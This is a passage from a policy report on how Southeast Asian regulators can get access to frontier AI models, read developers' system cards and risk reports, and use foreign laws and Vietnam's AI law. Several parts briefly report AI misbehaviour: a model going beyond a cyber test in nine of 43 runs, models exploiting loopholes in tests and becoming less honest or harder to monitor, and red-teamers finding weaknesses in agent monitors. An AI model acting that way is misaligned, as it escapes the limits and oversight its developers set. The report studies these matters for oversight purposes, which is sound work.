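Short deadlines are especially hard on teams that work in several languages. Writing 500 questions and adapting them into four more languages would take about 500 hours at the rates assumed earlier. A team that started when access opened would need more than twelve full-time writers to finish within a week, and would then have no time left to run the test. A Southeast Asian institute should therefore have its questions ready before requesting early access. A longer access period also has a drawback, because the developer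 may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

### Routes to a model and their terms

The simplest route is a paid interface. Any customer the developer accepts can send questions and pay by the token, without explaining the research. But customers must follow the developer's usage policy, and a tester who asks for 300 scam scripts is hard to distinguish from a scammer. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protection for such work. Developers also retire old versions, which can make a published result impossible to repeat.

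Researchers can instead apply for free access or credits, for example through Anthropic's programme for safety research. The table lists the published terms that Adan and colleagues found in December 2025.

| Provider | How long support lasts | Renewal | Published rules on publishing results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | One project; length not disclosed | New application, at OpenAI's discretion | None |
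| Anthropic | One project | New application | None |
| Google | Until the credits expire | New competitive application | None |
| Microsoft | Length of the credit agreement | New application | None |
| Amazon | 12 months | New competitive application | None |

None of these programmes renews automatically, and a provider can decline the next application without giving a reason. They suit a doctoral student with one experiment better than a ministry that wants to check every new version of a model. The lack of public rules on publishing results is also a risk, because a team may not learn what it can publish until it reads the private contract. The Lacuna Fund, a charitable dataset fund supported by Google's charitable arm, sets clearer terms by requiring grantees to make their data and results public.

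A developer may also agree to give an evaluator access to a model before release. Only this route can influence the decision to release a closed model, and it usually depends on an invitation. Evaluators don't need an invitation to test a model whose weights they can download.

### Who gets in before release

The evaluators that regularly get access to unreleased American models are mostly in the United States and Britain. Apollo and Britain's AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

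METR has also gained unusual access to developers' records. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in its earlier work with them. Even a small disclosure can be useful. In one evaluation, OpenAI said that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust that statement, but it gave METR a reason to think it hadn't missed something OpenAI had found.

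The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies. Draft European rules would give one regulator much stronger rights, including access to model weights, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

Developers reasonably worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk. Testers could use a remote interface that runs their analysis on the developer's own machines, so that the weights never leave, or they could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, which Casper and colleagues compare to the on-site inspection of nuclear facilities. For a team in Vientiane, the remote interface would be far cheaper than weeks in San Francisco.

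Evaluators also need to keep their test prompts private. If a Thai team sends its scam requests through an ordinary interface, the developer may see them and could train the next model on them. The research group MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Thai police might be more willing to share their records for a test with that protection.

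### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a selected group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Evaluators outside the group could not buy access or download the weights, regardless of their expertise or budget.

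JPMorgan Chase was a named launch partner. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access to the model or were testing it by the end of April, according to the Reuters journalists Ngui, Wee and Li (2026). Meanwhile, banks in Asia were tightening their checks on AI tools. The Star's *Asia regulators raise scrutiny on banks amid Mythos AI fears* (2026) reports that Singapore's financial regulator urged banks to fix security weaknesses and that South Korean agencies met to discuss the risk.

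Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said after the limited release that the government did not have the model and that he knew of no local bank with access, according to Tech Wire Asia. The government was working with partners that did have the model to learn about it. His statement covers only Singapore in the period after the release. Anthropic may have given others access later, and a bank in Jakarta or Bangkok may have had access without announcing it. But Singapore has the region's best-known testing institute and its largest banks, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic would have passed it over for a poorer neighbour.

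The restriction made sense as a security measure, since each additional user increased the risk of a leak. It also left Southeast Asian regulators dependent on others to learn how quickly the model could turn a flaw into a working attack, which they needed to know to judge the threat to their banks. Outsiders could learn something from what Anthropic and its partners published. In June, Epoch AI, an American research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

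That same month Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A Malaysian team could now buy black-box access, but if it asked for help with a cyberattack, the weaker model might answer, and the team could not be sure which model had. To learn what the stronger model could do, the team would have needed Anthropic to remove the safeguards.

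### Singapore's agreement with Microsoft

On 12 June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. Lee reports that the two will develop ways to test AI models, including for safety in different languages, and that Singapore is exploring how to get access to frontier models for testing. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with AISI and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

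Microsoft is an odd partner for this purpose because it is not a leading developer of frontier models. IMDA pointed out that Microsoft has its own model, MAI, and sells access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through its cloud service. But any paying customer can use that service, and Microsoft would presumably need the other companies' consent to let Singapore test their unreleased models or switch off their safeguards.

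Lee's account mentions no guaranteed access to unreleased models, no minimum testing period and no right to publish. Such a memorandum usually creates no legal duties. It may still lead to a firmer agreement, because staff who have worked together on a Malay or Tamil test are better placed to negotiate one. IMDA has also praised restricted releases, saying earlier access would help trusted partners strengthen their defences. That position makes sense for a country that expects to become a trusted partner, but it offers less to Cambodia.

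A middle-income country that negotiates its own agreement could ask for specific terms in writing. The most useful would be a list of the models it can test, 20 business days with each, access for named staff to a version without safeguards, and the right to publish after giving the company 30 days to fix any dangerous fault. Few developers would grant all of this to a new institute, but the ministry would at least learn from a refusal which questions about that company's models it could not expect to answer.

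### What open weights make possible

Anyone with enough computing power can study an open-weight model's internals and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back an evaluator's copy if it dislikes the findings. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen family. In a 2025 joint exercise, Singapore's institute used its own platform to test two open models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages.

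Downloading a model gives the evaluator white-box access, but seldom the training data, the developer's internal test results or anyone to ask about them. A Thai team could search a Qwen model for signs that it treats some political subjects differently, yet might never learn whether the developer intended this. The team also could not guarantee that the model had no hidden trigger. Methods for reading a model's internals remain imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so a search that finds nothing is only modest reassurance.

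Test results for a downloaded model are most useful when a clinic or start-up runs the same model unchanged, and much less useful for judging a product if a local firm retrained the model before building it in.

Findings about open models may not apply to closed ones. On MultiJail, Llama 3.1-8B had a large gap between languages and GPT-5.2 had almost none, so a regulator who had tested only Llama would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2. Some weaknesses do carry over, however. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model. A team that finds a weakness in an open model therefore has good reason to try it on closed models through a paid interface, which costs a few dollars.

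Open models also determine the minimum help that criminals can get from AI. If a retrained Qwen model writes convincing scripts for scam calls in Burmese, the gangs that run scam centres can get the same help, whatever safeguards OpenAI or Anthropic maintain. Qwen's developer can improve its next version but cannot recall the copies already in use. An evaluator who warns the developer privately before publishing therefore does less good than with a closed model, and police and banks may need the warning more.

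Practice on open models could eventually help a team test closed ones. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. A Malaysian institute could develop its tests on a downloaded model and give the finished code to the developer of a closed model, who would run it on the developer's own servers. The institute would not need to see the weights, but the developer would have to agree, and the institute would need some way to confirm that the code had run on the right model.

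## What foreign developers' own reports can and cannot tell a regulator

A developer that refuses to run a Malaysian institute's tests will usually still publish the results of its own tests. Most leading developers release a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Some also publish a risk report, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These documents contain much that no outsider could discover, but very little about Southeast Asia.

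### How a developer makes these reports

Anthropic published its 200-plus-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable. Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's staff chose the tests, decided whether to run each one on Fable or Mythos, and ran most of them in-house. Outside evaluators tested some versions of the model, and Anthropic considered their findings when it decided to release the model.

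The developer also decides what a result means. In biology tests of the next version, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have met it. Without that number, a reader can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

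A risk report covers several models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, with sections on misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. METR reviewed two of the sections. Claude reviewed one, but that review is hardly independent because Anthropic makes Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

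Developers leave out much of what a competitor would like to know. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

But these reports also disclose problems. The incident in The Next Web's headline comes from the August risk report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. An outsider could hardly have discovered this. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complied with harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A regulator can give more weight to such admissions than to companies' praise of their own models, because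 the companies had a commercial reason to leave the admissions out.

### What they contain about Southeast Asian languages

The September card has results from two multilingual tests, both of knowledge rather than safety. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. The public dataset includes Filipino, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, but not Thai, Burmese, Khmer or Lao. An Indonesian official learns little from the average about how well the model does in Indonesian, because it could be 94.0% even if the model scored 60% in one language. The second test covers English and ten languages of India, including Tamil, which many Malaysians and Singaporeans speak, but Anthropic again gives only an average.

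To test refusals for its April 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The differences between languages were minimal, according to a summary of the card, *Section 8*. This is mildly reassuring about Thai, since the seven languages use several scripts, but less so about Khmer and Lao, which have far less text on the web than any of the seven. Overall, Mythos Preview replied harmlessly to 97.84% of the harmful requests, only 1.4 percentage points below an earlier model, but it failed to do so for more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs.

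OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 gave a separate score for Indonesian, the only Southeast Asian language in its multilingual table. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave one figure for safety across languages, and only as a change from the previous model, so readers could not work out the new score without knowing the earlier one. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) was the most useful of these on regional languages, with separate results for Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. But it reported no tests of whether the models refuse harmful requests, and no outside safety testing. All three companies have since released newer models.

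The tests also reflect how developers expect people to use the models, or how their own staff use them. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A Jakarta bank that wants an AI agent to write software could learn something from this result, but a clinic would learn little.

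Outside testing does not fill these gaps. The card for Mythos 5.2 covers work by METR and AISI, but both groups mostly look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour by agents, and it is neither group's job to check whether a model gives good advice in Thai.

### A Thai health regulator reads a card

Suppose a hospital in Khon Kaen, in north-eastern Thailand, wants to put a chatbot based on Fable 5.1 on its website. Before the launch, an official at the health regulator reads the card Anthropic published in September, looking for answers to nine questions.

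| Question | Can the official find the answer? | What the card contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model give sound health advice? | Partly | A score of 66.7% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 patient conversations |
| Is the advice as good in Thai? | No | No Thai score in the health or language results |
| Does it steer dengue patients away from ibuprofen? | No | Only overall health scores |
| Does it handle harmful requests better than its predecessor? | Yes | Somewhat worse on single requests, about as well in longer conversations |
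| How does it respond to suicidal patients? | Partly | Tests on suicide and self-harm, but not on this hospital's chatbot |
| Which model will reply to a patient? | Partly | In the health tests, Claude Opus 5 took over when a safeguard blocked Fable |
| How much Thai was in the training data? | No | A general description of the sources |
| Did outsiders run the health tests? | No | Anthropic ran them, and another Claude model graded the replies |
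| Do the hospital's instructions and leaflets work? | No | Nothing, since only someone with the hospital's system can test this |

Experts wrote more than 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and a model earns points for meeting them, so a score of 66.7% does not mean that a third of the replies were dangerous. A reply can lose points for leaving out a useful question, and one that earns most of its points could still recommend the wrong drug. The score is more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 5 scored 67.1%, slightly higher than Fable 5.1, so the official could reasonably ask why the hospital had not chosen Opus.

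Claude Opus 4.8 graded the replies. An AI grader may favour models from its own family, but that matters less here because every model compared is a Claude. For the Thai replies, the bigger worry is that nobody has published how well this grader marks Thai.

Anthropic also reports that the safety instructions it uses on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The hospital's chatbot would lack such instructions unless the contractor wrote similar ones. A Thai official who read only the results obtained with those instructions would overestimate the safety of the hospital's version.

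The official would also need other documents. Anthropic explains on its product page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that it keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which matters when the messages describe symptoms. Many questions about biology go to an Opus model instead of Fable. Customers who build their own products have to set up this switch themselves, so if a contractor forgot, some patients might not get a useful reply.

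Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. A public hospital could easily take longer than that to choose a supplier, and the official would then have to start again with a new card.

### Does relying on these reports limit oversight?

According to one argument, a regulator who relies on developers' reports cannot oversee AI properly because the reports omit local conditions, nobody outside the company can check them, and the regulator has no other evidence. If all three premises are true, the regulator knows only what the developer chose to reveal and cannot tell whether it is correct or sufficient.

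Strong evidence supports the claim about local conditions. Thai scores are missing, and developers reveal little about the social effects of their models anywhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 183 later evaluations. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact.

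Some of the omissions would be easy to fix, though. A company that has tested a system in 42 languages already has a score for each and could publish them all. Southeast Asian health ministries could ask for this together, and a developer that wants their hospitals as customers would have little reason to refuse.

Outsiders can check some of the results in these reports. HealthBench, for example, is public, so a Thai team could translate 300 of its conversations and send them to Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At 600 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per conversation, the fee would be about $25. Once Thai doctors had checked the translations and graded a sample of the replies, the team would know whether the published score was a fair guide to the quality of the model's advice in Thai.

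The regulator could not check what happened inside the company in the same way. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had caused three security incidents during testing, US congressman Greg Casar asked the company for details. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. An official in Bangkok who wrote to the company would probably learn no more than a member of Congress did.

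The remaining premise, that the regulator has no other evidence, is the weakest. Reuel and colleagues found that academics, non-profits and other outsiders examined bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. The regulator can also commission a test or ask the hospital for its complaints records. Only the developer can provide information on a few subjects, which Reuel and colleagues say include the origin of training data and the labour behind content moderation. The developers they interviewed often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

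How much a regulator must rely on developers' reports depends on the question. When the decision concerns a hospital chatbot, a ministry can choose not to rely on them, because it can gather better evidence for a few tens of thousands of dollars. It has much less choice when the question is whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developers, or whether a company is losing control of its own research. No Southeast Asian government can investigate those questions by itself, and the effects of either problem would spread beyond California.

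### What METR found, and what it could not publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report give some idea of how much difference outside scrutiny makes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

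The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, rather than on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

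That distinction matters for planning, because an official who saw only Anthropic's rating might assume that good safeguards would keep the risk low in future models. If METR is right, that reassurance weakens as the models become more capable, even if the company changes nothing else.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give METR much closer access. Six METR staff would get nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators access like employees', with no veto over publication of their risk analysis"). Anthropic also provided hardware and a place to work.

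METR had extensive non-public data for its next review, in November. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models".

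The September card was more reassuring. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of its research was in line with current trends, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. Such testing can be light. When METR (2026) tested the previous model, Mythos 5, before its release in June, it used 38 difficult software tasks, a paid-style interface and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It found no sign of an unusual jump, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish the limits of the model's abilities. When a developer reports that outside testing was consistent with its own findings, it may therefore mean that the testers looked briefly and found nothing to contradict them.

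In November the public could see less of the evidence behind METR's view than in October. In a companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but also convenient for Anthropic. METR did win the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A regulator in Hanoi can use METR's assessment as a court uses testimony from an expert witness who has seen confidential files. The regulator can judge METR's record, terms of access and reasoning, but must take part of the evidence on trust.

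This kind of access also lets the reviewer ask questions. For an earlier review of the February risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and got replies to more than two dozen questions. A Thai official reading the public version gets neither the extra material nor the replies.

### Using what others publish

Supporters of relying on foreign evidence can fairly argue that not every country needs its own METR, because test results can be copied for free. Officials in Manila could read AISI's account of the July incident on the same day as officials in Brussels. Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company published this assessment in October alongside an independent one by AISI, so readers could compare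 two accounts of the same events.

A Philippine bank could act on this without running any test, either by keeping its own AI agents off the open internet or by requiring a person to approve anything they send outside the bank. The bank would know that the behaviour was possible, but it could not use the rate of nine in 43 to predict how an ordinary customer-service agent would behave, because the model's cyber safeguards were off.

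Foreign evidence is best on dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with cyberattacks or an agent that ignores its limits. It is worst on the matters that a Southeast Asian ministry has to decide most often, because AISI has no reason to study local details such as which fever remedies people use in Isan. Foreign testers can also stop testing. Bengio and colleagues point out that most risk management is still voluntary, and that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. A country that relied entirely on AISI would repeat its mistakes.

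Using foreign reports well also takes skilled staff. Someone has to notice that METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with its reasons, or that the 42-language average leaves out Thai. One full-time reader, at the $57,000 a year assumed earlier for technical staff, could follow the main developers' cards and write two pages on each for health, banking and education officials. Laos or Timor-Leste might do best to hire such a reader first, before running any tests.

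### What foreign laws will make public

Until recently, developers published these reports voluntarily, but laws in Europe and three American states now require some of them. The details below on New York and California come mostly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on Illinois's audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | What it requires of large developers | Timing |
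| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | A public summary of training data; evidence on serious risks for the regulator | Full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
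| Illinois, SB 315 | A yearly independent audit, among other duties | In effect from January 2027; audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's description of how it will identify and manage serious risks. Anyone in Southeast Asia can read one and compare it with what the company later does. California also requires the report on each new model to list the languages it supports, but this may be of little practical help to a Thai official. Anthropic's September card, for example, says that Claude is multilingual, usually replies in the user's language and varies in quality between languages. The official could still ask the company whether it considers Thai supported, and on what evidence.

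Much of the rest goes only to the home authorities. Companies in California send incident reports to the state's emergency services office, which publishes only anonymised summaries. In Europe, developers that follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI send full reports on their models' risks to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may get a summary. The Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission makes a company repair a model that it sells worldwide, Thailand benefits too, unless the company limits the repair to Europe. Nothing obliges the Commission to share its file with Thailand.

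The Illinois audits could become the most useful of these sources, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework. Their value abroad will depend on how much of each audit the public can read.

These laws also mainly address very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad dengue advice that reaches patients one at a time would not qualify, even if it killed more people in total. Thai authorities are still responsible for deciding whether the Khon Kaen hospital may use its chatbot and for finding out what happens to its patients, with whatever powers Thai law gives them.

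European law may help the hospital's contractor more directly. It requires developers to give technical information to companies that build products on their models, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. A Thai contractor may have no legal right to this information, but the developer has already written it for European customers. The hospital could make access to it a condition of the contract.

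### The comparison with medicines

Medicines regulators in smaller countries seldom repeat the whole assessment of a new drug, and often rely on one by a trusted authority, such as the European Medicines Agency or the US Food and Drug Administration. The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages this in its *Good reliance practices* (2021), provided the regulator still makes its own decision and takes responsibility for it. Under one WHO procedure, participating regulators receive the full assessment and inspection reports in confidence and aim to decide within 90 days. If Thailand can approve a cancer drug this way, it may seem reasonable for it to rely on existing tests of a chatbot too.

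Reliance on foreign evidence in medicine already allows for local differences. Carbamazepine, a common epilepsy drug, can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction in people who carry a particular gene variant. The variant is rare in Europeans but fairly common in Thais, so doctors in Thailand have good reason to test for it before prescribing the drug. A Thai regulator could similarly accept foreign evidence on an AI model's general abilities and test whatever is likely to differ in Thailand, above all language and local diseases.

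For AI, regulators usually have no trusted decision to rely on. Before a drug goes on sale, a public authority examines the maker's trial data, can inspect its factories and may refuse approval. No American or European authority approves general-purpose models this way before release. If the Thai regulator relied on Anthropic's card, it would be doing something closer to approving a drug based on the manufacturer's own trial summary. METR's reviews are a better basis, but METR can't refuse anyone a licence and has no confidential channel for sending the Thai regulator the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

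Drugs also change less often than AI systems. A tablet sold in Khon Kaen should match the one tested in Europe, and a manufacturer that changes the formula normally has to tell the regulator. Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after its release, without changing the name, so that they would block fewer harmless questions. The change probably helped hospitals, but it means a product can behave differently in June and September under the same name. The hospital's contractor can also change how it behaves by rewriting one paragraph of its instructions.

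A Thai regulator could borrow another rule from medicines regulation and require the hospital to report any change to the model, the safeguards or the instructions. After each change, the hospital would rerun a fixed set of perhaps 300 Thai messages and send the regulator the results. Anthropic does not tell customers about every adjustment, so the hospital should also run the set every month.

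## Legal powers over foreign suppliers and local users of AI

A Thai regulator can order the Khon Kaen hospital to rerun its tests because the hospital's building, staff and bank account are all in Thailand. The model's developer may have no staff or assets there, and may not even have a contract with the hospital if a local contractor bought access to the model through a cloud company. A big market gives a government some leverage over foreign developers, since few companies would give up Indonesia's market of 280 million people to avoid a reporting rule. Laos has fewer than 8 million people, and a developer that disliked a Laotian rule could stop serving the country.

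Governments in the region have the most power over deployers, the banks, hospitals and ministries that use foreign models. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, argues that even if a foreign supplier ignores the rules, the regulator can hold the local institution responsible for checking the model it chose. This also puts some pressure on the supplier. If Vietnam's central bank made every bank ask for the same test results, the supplier would face the demand from dozens of paying customers instead of a single foreign regulator. But a hospital can't repair a model, so it can only change the instructions, limit the chatbot to safer subjects or stop using it.

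### Vietnam's law, applied to a loan

Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to foreign companies that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but not to systems used only for defence, security or cryptography, according to the government's translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026).

Suppose a bank in Da Nang buys a tool that decides on small-business loans. A Singaporean company built the tool on an American company's model and sells it under its own name. Under the law, the Singaporean company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the American company is a developer. The provider has to assign its system to one of three risk classes before anyone uses it.

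| Class | Which systems belong to it | Main duties | How the state checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Those that could significantly harm life, health, rights or public interests | File and notify the classification, pass a conformity assessment, manage risks, keep humans in control | Periodic inspections |
| Medium | Those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | File and notify the classification, be open about the use of AI | Reports, random sampling or assessments by independent organisations |
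| Low | All others | Answer to the authorities if something seems wrong | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

Decree 142, which filled in many of the details from 1 May, relies on providers to classify their own systems honestly. The provider declares the system's class on a government portal, which automatically issues an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The code shows only that a declaration was submitted, not that it is accurate. If inspectors later find the declaration false, the authorities can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

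The definition of high risk is broad, but the strict duties apply only to systems on a much narrower list. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, names 46 systems, 31 of them in transport, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). One entry covers tools that score borrowers and grant credit without independent approval by a credit officer. Many entries apply only where no human meaningfully reviews the output, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

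The Da Nang bank could therefore take its tool off the list by having an officer approve every decision. An officer who handled 200 applications in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, and might agree with the tool almost every time. An inspector could ask how often officers overrule the tool, and could have the bank insert a few plainly wrong recommendations to see whether officers catch them.

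The list does not cover hospital chatbots, because both of its healthcare entries concern AI used in surgery. A Vietnamese chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to dengue patients would be medium-risk at most, and its provider would mainly have to make clear to patients that they were talking to a machine. The authorities could still examine the chatbot in a random check or suspend it after a serious incident. The prime minister, who issues the list, could close this gap by adding chatbots that give medical advice without a clinician's review.

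### Who can assess a system in Vietnam

A listed system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change. Decision 33 specifies which systems need a certificate from an organisation that the state has registered or recognised. For the rest, the provider may assess its own system or hire such an organisation.

The assessor checks whether the system meets the law's requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as risk management, data quality, records and human control. These requirements set no maximum error rate. An assessor could confirm that the loan tool's provider has a procedure for finding bias without learning how often the tool turns down creditworthy women.

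Vietnam probably doesn't have enough people to do this work well. In March, Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues (2026) found in *Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI* ("The conformity assessment mechanism for AI systems") that independent assessors had limited specialised capacity and that Vietnam had no set of national technical standards for AI. They also criticised the law for lacking measurable criteria and guidance on accepting foreign assessments. Vietnam has a national version of the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to VietQ's *Chuẩn hóa hệ thống quản lý AI* (2026) ("Standardising AI management systems"). But, like SIRIM's certificates in Malaysia, it covers management rather than how well a particular tool works.

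The shortage will probably vary by sector. Vietnam has inspected vehicles for decades, and its inspection bodies could learn to test some of the 31 transport systems. Testing a loan tool requires a statistician with access to the bank's records more than a laboratory, and Vietnamese universities can supply statisticians. Foreign firms, such as the five that Singapore has accredited, could also help if Vietnam recognised them. The law requires assessors to be independent, but assessors hired by providers would face the same commercial pressure as Singapore's testing firms.

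Cost may be a problem for smaller companies. Đào and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that complying with the European Union's planned rules could cost up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That estimate covers far more than testing and predates the final European law. The five-language test priced earlier at about $31,100 would cost less than a tenth as much. Vietnam's law also promises to help small companies with assessment costs.

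The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates oversight. Legislators dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The law also requires the state to promote AI through a development fund, incentives and public purchasing. The ministry may therefore hesitate to suspend a product the government has helped pay for, much as MY-AISafe may hesitate to criticise a project of its parent corporation.

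### How far the law reaches abroad

If the loan tool is high-risk, the Singaporean company must name a legal point of contact in Vietnam. If the tool also needs outside certification, the company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins note that Decree 142 leaves unclear how these requirements apply to services sold across borders. Officials can summon a representative, but someone running a one-person office in Hanoi is unlikely to know how the developer trained the model.

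The American developer would probably need no contact point, because that duty falls on providers. Decree 142 also leaves models out of its risk classification unless they are part of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. Developers must, however, help repair a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. If the American company ignored these duties, Vietnam could do little except act against the products built on its model.

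Vietnamese inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and training data to find the cause of a violation or an incident. These include some records that an ordinary black-box tester lacks, but inspectors have no clear right to white-box access because the duty to explain a system does not extend to its source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. Logs would be enough to compare the loan tool's approval rates for men and women, but not to rule out a hidden trigger.

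The law doesn't give universities or other outsiders a right to test a system. It also forbids exploiting research or auditing to break other laws, so a cautious university lawyer could advise against probing a bank's chatbot without permission. The government could remove that doubt by publishing rules for good-faith testing.

Compensation rules may provide more leverage over foreign suppliers than inspection does. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally compensate the victim, and can then seek repayment from the provider or developer, subject to their contracts. A shopkeeper in Da Nang harmed by a bank's AI system could therefore claim against the local bank instead of a company in California, and the bank would have a reason to negotiate repayment terms before signing with a supplier. But the rule covers only high-risk systems.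 A bank could avoid both this liability and the assessment by having a credit officer review the system's decisions, even hurriedly, though ordinary civil law would still apply.

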